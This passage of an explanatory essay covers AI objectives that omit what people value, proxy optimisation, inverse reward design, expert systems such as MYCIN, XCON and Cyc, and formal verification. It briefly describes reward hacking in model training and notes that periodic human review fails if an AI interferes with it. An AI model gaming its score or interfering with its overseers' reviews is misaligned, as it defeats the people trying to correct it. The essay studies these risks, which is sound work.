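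None of this establishes that an AI's internal concepts are natural latents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that a network could produce the same text as people while using totally different concepts, although its author does not expect this. Wentworth and Lorell cite some encouraging evidence. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have divided the world into likely meanings. Researchers also find many recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can often merge parts of separately trained networks. But when a reader asked about applications, one of the two replied that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused. Wentworth and Lorell want to complete the theory first.

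The things people care about most may also not be natural in this sense. One reader of their work expects an AI to have an unambiguous equivalent of "tree" but not of "happiness", which may be a useful category only to minds like ours. Another points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not reveal. For example, a patient's pain may leave little trace in a video of the room or in a nurse's notes. If neither record determines the pain, the theorem does not guarantee that an AI that predicts both records perfectly has any concept of it.

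## Objectives that leave something out

An AI can understand a problem and still do nothing about it, like the triage program whose goal left out the exhausted woman's delay. This can happen without an ontological crisis, since neither the AI's concepts nor the world has to change. Designers often write a goal as a score based on a fixed list of features, such as waiting time and cost, and people usually care about something that isn't on the list. How much the omission matters depends largely on how hard the AI optimizes the score.

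### How listed features crowd out the rest

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and an AI whose goal mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They assume the following:

- The person's utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- The attributes compete for shared resources. If *s* lists the level of every attribute, only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, and *C* rises with each attribute. Once the AI reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
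- Each attribute has a minimum level.
- The AI's goal, called the proxy, rises with each listed attribute and ignores the others. The AI keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If an unlisted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

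Suppose a clinic has 100 staff hours a day to divide between treating patients (*x*) and talking with them (*y*). The benefit to patients is √*x* + √*y*, so the first hours of either activity are worth more than later ones. The designers tell an AI to maximise hours of treatment.

| Hours treating | Hours talking | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (start) | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
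| 100 (end) | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the AI helps, and managers who reviewed it at 50 hours would conclude that the goal was good. By 90 hours the improvement has disappeared. At 100 hours nobody talks to patients, and they are about 21% worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being. Whichever two the proxy included, total utility eventually fell below its starting level.

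The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of large AI models. Early on, high-scoring answers tend to be good. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that the scoring system has rarely had to score, and the score starts to depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Driving an unlisted attribute to its minimum is not always disastrous. If the benefit in the clinic were *x* + *y*, every way of dividing the 100 hours would be equally good. The second theorem gives two conditions for severe harm. Loosely, the first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that some unlisted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold,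 the AI eventually pushes utility below any given level.

For example, let *x* and *y* measure changes from today, with *x* + *y* ≤ 0 and utility −*e*⁻ˣ − *e*⁻ʸ. Each further gain in *x* or *y* adds less utility than the one before, and each further loss removes more. Utility starts at −2. It falls to about −20 when the AI has raised *x* to 3 and lowered *y* to −3, and to about −22,000 at 10 and −10. If *y* can't fall below −3, utility falls no further than about −20.

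Real cases may not meet these assumptions. Many systems never fully optimize their proxy, and moderate optimization can be beneficial, as the clinic's first 40 extra hours of treatment were. An unlisted attribute may also use none of the resources the AI needs for its objective. For example, an AI that reallocates staff hours has no reason to change the colour of the clinic's walls.

Later theoretical work has found both harmful and useful errors. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers researchers who screen an AI's possible values using an imperfect representation of human values. In its simplest model, any nontrivial error in the representation lets some catastrophic values through, although a second theorem shows that more error is tolerable when people regard more outcomes as perfect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors in a proxy help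 training. Training can stall for a very long time on mediocre answers, and a proxy that scores these answers lower than they deserve can speed it up. This result is about wrong scores, so it gives little reassurance about a proxy that omits a feature altogether.

### Limiting impact and updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first makes the AI keep every unlisted attribute at its current level, so that any rise in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. In the clinic, the AI would have to preserve the 90 hours of talking, so it could add treatment only if it found hours that staff were wasting. This remedy is hard to apply because the AI has to protect things its goal does not name. Researchers have tried to solve this by penalising changes to the world as a whole, but an AI cannot measure a change that its ontology cannot represent.

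In the second remedy, a person reviews the AI's work at regular intervals and either revises the proxy or switches the AI off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the AI could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it lowers unlisted attributes only as far as needed to raise listed ones.

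The person should then list the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the clinic, an extra hour of treatment initially adds 0.158 utility and an extra hour of talking adds 0.053, so the person should list treatment. At 50 hours each, an extra hour of either adds 0.071, and the person should stop the AI. The guarantee holds only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews and does not interfere with them.

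Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each review, the person lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds all the others fixed. Under some further technical conditions, the world then converges to the state the person likes best. But someone still has to notice at each review which attributes matter most, and regular reviews will not protect conversation at the clinic if nobody there thinks to measure it.

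### Terrain the designers forgot

An AI could assume from the start that its goal is incomplete, instead of waiting for a person to correct it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who tests a robot on grass and dirt and writes a reward that works well there. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. Let *w* be the written reward and *w*\* the true one. The robot assumes that

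P(*w* given *w*\*) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour that *w* produces in the test environment),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The test environment contained no lava, so the engineer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or deadly. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and plans for the worst reward it considers plausible.

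Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step. A direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps and avoids it. A robot that takes its reward literally gives lava a score of 0, so it chooses the direct route. A robot that considers lava scores of −10, 0 and +10 plausible, and plans for the worst case, chooses the detour, because the direct route could score −15 and the detour scores −8.

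Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots using the method entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that optimized the stated reward as written, even when they had no feature for lava and saw only 50 numerical readings for each square.

The problem became much harder when a classifier labelled every square of terrain as grass, dirt or target before the robot evaluated it. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, which the robot was trying to reach. Every method did worse than with the raw readings. The fixed categories had discarded some of the information that could have shown the robot that the lava was unfamiliar.

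A robot that is cautious about everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask its designer. The method also needs the set of candidate rewards to include a reasonable approximation of the true reward, so it is still vulnerable to a misspecified model.

### Orders and corrections that fit no listed feature

People also reveal what they want by giving orders, but a robot that lacks the relevant feature may misread those orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from imperfect orders and then decides whether to obey each one. With the right features, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys, because it can ignore the person's mistakes.

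A robot whose model of human preferences is missing features disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose a passenger orders a self-driving car to take a slow, expensive route because it is beautiful. If the car considers only time and cost, this route is not the best however it weighs them, so it treats the order as a mistake. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed too often but eventually learned the right preferences. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err towards including too many features. Their simulation did not include the kind of false assumption that made extra hypotheses harmful in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments.

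They also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. A robot with a complete list of features nearly always would, because some set of preferences can usually explain a single order. If the robot often would not have obeyed, its list is probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots that used the test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

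*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a real robot arm to test a way of detecting missing features. In the arm's model, the probability that a person chooses a movement is proportional to *e* raised to the power −β × cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of the features on the arm's list. A high β means the person's movements are close to ideal for those weights, and β = 0 means they look random. Instead of fixing β, the arm estimates it together with the weights, from 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. If only the lowest values of β fit, whatever the weights, the listed features don't explain what the person is doing.

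Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm could represent their preferences using only three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the arm high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the arm had no feature, its confidence was low for every set of weights. But from a different starting position, some of the movements that protected the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the arm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

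In a later study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. One version learned from every push, and the other learned less from pushes it could not explain, which it identified by how much effort the person seemed to waste. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, so a sideways push that also lowers the cup probably has another purpose.

When the push concerned a missing feature, the second version came significantly closer to the behaviour that participants were supposed to teach (p = 0.001; chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in a thousand studies). When the feature was on the list, the two versions did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second version. They did not rate it significantly better at understanding the task, which makes sense because discounting a push can prevent a wrong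 lesson without teaching the right one.

The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a person who does not behave as the arm's model predicts. It works less well with longer or more flexible lists of features, because something on them will fit almost any single push. Designers who follow Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features may therefore find it harder to notice the ones still missing.

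### Letting people extend the list

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method called feature expansive reward learning, in which people teach a robot a feature it lacks. To teach the robot not to pass over a laptop, a person moves its arm a few times from above the laptop to somewhere safe. A neural network then learns a feature whose value is high at the start of each movement and falls along the way.

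Other recent research has focused on asking people better questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that when a feature varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on something else. Their robot says which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations, which recovered people's preferences better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same idea to choose which behaviours people should compare. Both methods start with a list of candidate features, so neither robot can ask about a feature that is not on the list.

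Language models offer a quicker way to change a robot's list of features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a system called FLEX revises the list when a person types a correction. If the person writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronics and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. It also writes the code that measures the new feature.

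The researchers ran seven simulated navigation tests, scored from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored 1.00 when one was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Another system started from an exhaustive list of features and deleted those that seemed irrelevant. Its scores fell as low as 0.43, so a very long list did not work as well as the right one. The researchers designed the tests around FLEX's three operations, which favoured it. But in a separate study, twelve people who corrected a simulated robot arm rated FLEX significantly better than both alternatives at understanding their intent.

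FLEX fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive, because it relies on the language model's common sense about what people usually want. It will readily infer that someone who protects a laptop also wants to protect a phone, but it is less likely to work out why someone wants the robot to stay away from an old napkin.

### Goals written in ordinary language

If a language model can turn a sentence into a list of features, designers might be able to skip the list and state the goal in sentences. The companies that make the leading language models do something similar, though they combine broad principles with firm rules.

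Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. The company had previously trained Claude on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one of the main problems with the old guidelines was that Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

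In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to setting clear rules, because rules cannot cover every situation. But it accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. It therefore keeps some absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be especially serious. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, gives the ban on helping with biological weapons as an example.

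OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier edition set out a chain of command that put OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it wanted people to be able to customise its models and explore ideas freely, with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. OpenAI keeps revising the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. These revisions resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which people change the goal as they discover what it lacks.

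An advantage of ordinary language is that a general word can cover cases nobody listed. If the clinic's managers tell an AI to run the clinic in the patients' interests, and the AI understands the phrase, it may keep time for conversation even though the managers never mentioned it.

Such a goal is harder to check, though. A program can verify that the clinic schedules at least 20 hours of talking a day, but deciding whether it serves its patients' interests takes judgement, and reasonable people may disagree. OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Model Spec, but such tests cover only a sample of conversations. If 1,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rate could be even higher in unfamiliar situations, for which Anthropic wants Claude to rely on judgement. However, the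 University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that while much of the constitution consists of broad principles, it also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives examples that help people interpret the model's decisions.

A goal in ordinary language may also turn back into a proxy during training. According to Azar, Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training data and to rank Claude's answers. A ranking is a kind of score, and it can leave out something that the written principle covers. The published constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but finding out what Claude has learned from it requires studying the model.

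## The record of expert systems

People wrote the rules of expert systems by hand, so they can find out which concepts a system uses by reading its rules rather than studying its behaviour. From the 1970s onwards, universities and companies built these systems for jobs as different as prescribing antibiotics and assembling computers. Their history provides decades of evidence about how closed vocabularies work in practice.

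### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It asked questions about the patient, and the doctor answered in single words or set phrases. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) explains that its medical reasoning consisted of if–then rules. There were 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978.

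One rule applies to an organism that is Gram-negative (it does not hold a certain purple stain), rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in oxygen). The rule assigns a certainty factor of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. A medical expert supplied this number, on a scale from −1 (disproved) to +1 (proved).

Suppose MYCIN assigns a certainty of 1.0 that the organism is Gram-negative, 0.8 that it is rod-shaped and 0.6 that it is aerobic. MYCIN takes the lowest of these values, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own strength, 0.8, to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. If another rule gives the same conclusion a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN adds half of the remaining gap to 1, for a total of 0.74.

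In 1975, the rules could refer to only 65 properties, and the designers fixed the permitted values of many of them. An organism's identity, for example, had to come from the program's list of bacteria. Shortliffe acknowledged that it was "a dubious assumption" that the properties covered everything clinically relevant.

MYCIN's use of certainty factors instead of ordinary probabilities let it leave an organism unidentified when the evidence was weak. A program that must divide 100% of its confidence among four options has to give at least one of them 25% or more, but MYCIN's certainty factors for competing organisms could add up to much less than 1. If none was above 0.2, the program treated the identity as unknown. It did not distinguish, however, between a listed organism with little evidence behind it and one that was missing from the list.

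### A blinded comparison with doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the MYCIN program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one source was a computer.

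| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 2 of 50 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

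MYCIN led the best-rated Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study shows that it performed about as well as the specialists, not that it was better than all of them. MYCIN also prescribed sparingly. The doctors who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of these one drug or none would have been enough.

A fixed list has an advantage here, because a rare disease stays on it once someone has entered it. Yu and colleagues make this point about MYCIN, quoting a medical maxim that a doctor has to think of a disease to recognise it. Five of the seven missed pathogens in the study came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. One subtle clue was that the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before reaching hospital. MYCIN checked for such clues systematically in every case.

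All ten patients had meningitis, however, and MYCIN's treatment covered the pathogen in every case. People had also already summarized each patient's illness in writing. The study therefore measured how well MYCIN chose among the concepts it had, and did not test what it would do when it lacked the right concept.

### Cholera and other cases outside the list

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, wrote that MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were hardly part of it, because the program dealt with one patient at a time and never compared two. McCarthy thought this would make it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

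If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills by draining water from the body, so the urgent treatment is to replace fluids. MYCIN matched bacteria with drugs that kill them, and its ontology had no concept for keeping the patient alive in the meantime.

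New bacteria could produce a more visible failure. MYCIN answered unfamiliar names with "unrecognized response", which at least told the doctor that the name was not on its list. Scientists identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished. A doctor who entered its properties instead of its name might have had no warning. It is an aerobic Gram-negative rod, so the rule described above would have counted these properties as evidence that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, which it does not.

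McCarthy called systems like this "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. Cholera was outside MYCIN's intended scope, and McCarthy expected a doctor to realise that the diarrhoea needed treatment. The example shows how the program could fail, but nobody was harmed.

MYCIN never went into routine use. Some experts told McCarthy that selling it to doctors would be acceptable if someone kept it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and drugs. Others thought it was nowhere near ready because it could not recognise its limits. The disagreement was partly about whether doctors would read and understand a description of those limits.

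### XCON and the cost of keeping a list current

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, did use an expert system every day. Customers could choose from a wide variety of parts for its VAX computers, and a typical machine had about 90. Some orders lacked essential parts or included incompatible ones. Polit explains in *R1 And Beyond* that DEC's technical editors had checked orders by hand, which caused delays, and that many attempts to automate the work had failed. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University then built XCON, originally called R1, which corrected each order and worked out where the parts should go in the cabinets.

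XCON was a commercial success. Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, report that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders would have contained a mistake.

The task suited a closed vocabulary because DEC decided which parts existed. But DEC kept introducing parts, and XCON had to change with them. It had about 750 rules when it arrived at DEC in 1980 and 2,500 by the time of Polit's 1984 article. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 and estimated that about half the rules changed every year. That is about 12 rules each working day. New products account for only some of these changes, since DEC's staff also corrected errors and extended XCON to other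 machines.

According to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Parts compete for space and power, so a rule for a new part can affect rules for existing ones. DEC developed a new programming language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began rewriting XCON in it.

The DEC engineers who first took over XCON had no experience with expert systems and needed about a year, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC had an advantage that few other users have, because it knew about each new product before any customer could order it, whereas a hospital, for example, gets no advance notice of a new disease.

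### Why AM ran out of new concepts

A program that could extend its own vocabulary would need less of this labour. The computer scientist Doug Lenat had already built one, AM, for his doctorate. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes it as exploring elementary mathematics by defining new concepts, collecting data about them and proposing conjectures that connected them.

AM stored concepts as short LISP programs and altered these programs to create new concepts. One program tested whether two lists were identical by comparing their first items, then applying the same test to the rest of the lists. Without the comparison of first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the concept of number. AM went on to reach prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most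 of its other concepts were well known or useless. One useless operation checked whether two things were equal, then put the answer, "true" or "false", into an unrelated collection.

Eventually AM stopped making interesting discoveries. The original diagnosis, as Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, was that AM could not invent new heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next) for the fields it opened up. Lenat therefore designed his next program, EURISKO, to study heuristics as well. Lenat (1983) reports results from eight subjects, including naval fleet design and biological evolution, and says the program also discovered new "slots", the kinds of property that describe a concept.

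Work on EURISKO also suggested that AM had done well partly because LISP suits mathematics, so a small change to a short LISP program often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. In other subjects, people first had to design a notation in which small changes made sense. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown conclude that finding suitable representations was as serious a problem as helping people enter knowledge. They were therefore trying to make EURISKO extend its vocabulary of slots whenever it started on a new subject.

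AM could define any number of concepts, but its designers later said that its primitives strongly influenced which ones it was likely to find. Testing this explanation properly would require running the same program on the same subject with different notations.

### Cyc and the brittleness hypothesis

Lenat came to believe that AI programs failed to scale up because they lacked general knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) started from McCarthy's criticism of brittle systems and argued that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on general facts, common sense and analogies with other subjects when their specialised knowledge fails. They proposed to spend a decade building a huge store of such knowledge, and hypothesised that it would make programs less brittle and new knowledge easier to add.

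In one example, Cyc has learned to compare medicine with warfare, so that infection corresponds to invasion and drugs to weapons. If it has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could suggest a medical counterpart. It could also create a new property, susceptibility to weapons, by analogy with susceptibility to drugs. People would write the initial ontology, and Cyc would then help extend it.

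Even a simple sentence could require new concepts. "Grebes have small wings" might mean that the wings are short compared with a metre stick, with the bird's other body parts, or with the wings of other water birds. Lenat and colleagues identified six possible meanings and gave each its own slot. In the article they were encoding, the sentence meant that grebes have small wings for their bodies compared with other water birds.

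Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that after a decade and a "person-century" of work, Cyc had roughly 100,000 basic concepts and a million hand-written assertions. One assertion was that a lump of peanut butter cut in half gives two lumps of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Cyc could also combine concepts, so it could refer to liquid nitrogen by applying a general "liquid form" function to nitrogen.

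Cyc's builders at first stripped as much context as they could from its assertions and put them all in one pool. But a rule such as "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is wrong during heart surgery and in total darkness. They therefore assigned each assertion to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as adequate light. When Cyc uses an assertion in another context, it has to carry over any assumptions of the original context that the new one lacks. Assertions that would contradict each other in a single pool can therefore coexist, and Cyc had several different models of time. Contexts also ease the qualification problem by reducing the need to write every exception into every rule, but someone still has to create a context for situations such as heart surgery.

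Cyc's builders had to change how it represented knowledge as well as enlarge it. The original notation was awkward for statements that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so they moved to a more expressive logic. They also abandoned numerical certainty factors. Lenat explains that builders of expert systems end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly override another, which becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are writing hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treated most assertions as true by default and compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

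### Disagreement about Cyc

In 1995 Lenat expected machine learning and language understanding to take over much of the work of adding knowledge to Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for use. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), from Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, still described a large team "painstakingly" formalising rules that by then numbered in the tens of millions. Cycorp presented Cyc as an alternative to machine learning that could explain its results and did not need large amounts of training data.

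Liu judges the project much more harshly in *Cyc*, an obituary for it that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. Liu counts 40 years of work, 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 per rule, and concludes that Cyc never reached "intellectual maturity". Liu adds that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came, and criticises Cycorp's secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what Cyc could do.

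Others were more sympathetic. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic, though he never managed to use it himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, argues that AI researchers still have to solve Lenat's problem of making machines represent and reason about common sense, but he does not expect Cyc to replace language models.

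One of Lenat's own examples helps assess these verdicts. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. In 1995 Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle such questions, so people first had to enter the necessary knowledge by hand. Leading language models now answer them correctly after training on text, without Cyc's axioms. This is strong evidence against Lenat's method, but it does not refute the brittleness hypothesis, because language models also have very broad knowledge, which may be why they handle unfamiliar cases so much better than MYCIN did. They lack Cyc's main advantage for oversight, a set of concepts that people wrote and can read.

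### The limits of case histories

Much of this record comes from people with a stake in it. MYCIN's developers took part in its evaluation, Polit worked for DEC, and Cycorp was promoting its own product. McCarthy had argued for research on common sense since 1958 and chose an example of a system lacking it. Companies also have more reason to write about systems that succeeded than about ones they abandoned.

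Case histories can show that a particular failure is possible, and often explain how it happens, but they cannot show how common it is. Even MYCIN's perfect score on ten pathogens is weak evidence of reliability. If the cases had been a random sample, the true rate of missed pathogens could have been as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

MYCIN and XCON had weaknesses besides a closed vocabulary. They had no senses, so people had to describe every case to them in the permitted terms, and they did not learn from the results of their decisions. A doctor who gave a cholera patient only antibiotics would see the patient getting worse and try something else, but MYCIN would give the same advice for the next patient. The histories of these systems therefore cannot show how much of the harm came from the fixed vocabulary and how much from the lack of perception and learning.

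### Language models with hand-built ontologies

Engineers can now combine the two approaches by connecting a language model to a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose terms often come from a hand-built ontology. The result depends on whether the graph or the model produces the answer. Suppose the graph uses MYCIN's ontology and a doctor asks how to treat cholera. If the model only translates the question into a formal query, the answer comes from the graph, which can supply an antibiotic but has no concept of dehydration. If the model instead writes the answer using relevant facts from the graph, it can add from its training that the patient urgently needs fluids. It can also add something false, so someone may want to check its answer against formal rules.

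Language models can also help maintain an ontology. FLEX, the 2026 system that revises a robot's list of features when a person types a correction, does on a small scale what XCON's staff did by hand. But DEC had to keep thousands of interacting rules consistent, which is much harder.

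## Formal specifications and the gap between model and world

Testing checks whether a program obeys its rules in a sample of cases, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers write a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do, and software checks each step of a proof that the program does it. The proof covers only what the specification can express.

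Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement. The engineers can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. But if their formal language can describe only inputs and outputs, not running time, they cannot require the program to finish within a second, and a program that takes a century to sort ten names would still be provably correct.

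### Mathematics

Formal verification works best in pure mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic announced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2). Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives the proof's length as 13 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language.

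Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, has a fixed set of primitives and rules for combining them. It has no built-in concept of an elliptic curve, but mathematicians can define one from the primitives and then use it to define something more complicated. They can do this indefinitely without changing the kernel.

This works partly because Lean's primitives are rich enough to define nearly everything mathematicians study, and partly because a mathematical object has only the properties that follow from its definition, so the definition can't leave out any facts about it. People can still define the wrong object by mistake, but to know what Anthropic proved, a reader needs to check only the definitions of the concepts in the theorem's statement, such as whole numbers and powers. A strange definition elsewhere in the 13 million lines could make the proof harder to follow, but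 it could not make the theorem false if the kernel works correctly.

The kernel itself can contain bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that would have let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In September the security company Trail of Bits used another bug to get Lean to accept a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot.

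One defence is to check important proofs with several kernels written by different people, and Lean (2026) lists at least four. This helps but is not foolproof. According to Lean (2026), an independent kernel called nanoda did not share one of the July bugs, but it had a different bug, and a single fake proof could exploit both.

### Bugs in verified software

A software specification must include assumptions about the networks, disks and memory the software uses. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated how often such assumptions fail in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They studied three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers so that the data survive if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly. After more than eight months, the researchers had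 found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The server assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

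Most of the bugs were serious, and nine of the 11 in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The lack of protocol bugs is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature unverified systems have many. The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests. The researchers built testing tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

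In one case, the verified code behaved as proved but still crashed the server. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function that built a list of the requests that computer had missed ran out of stack, a type of memory. The proof did not cover how much stack the function used. The programmers could not easily fix the bug because their method did not describe memory in the detail they needed.

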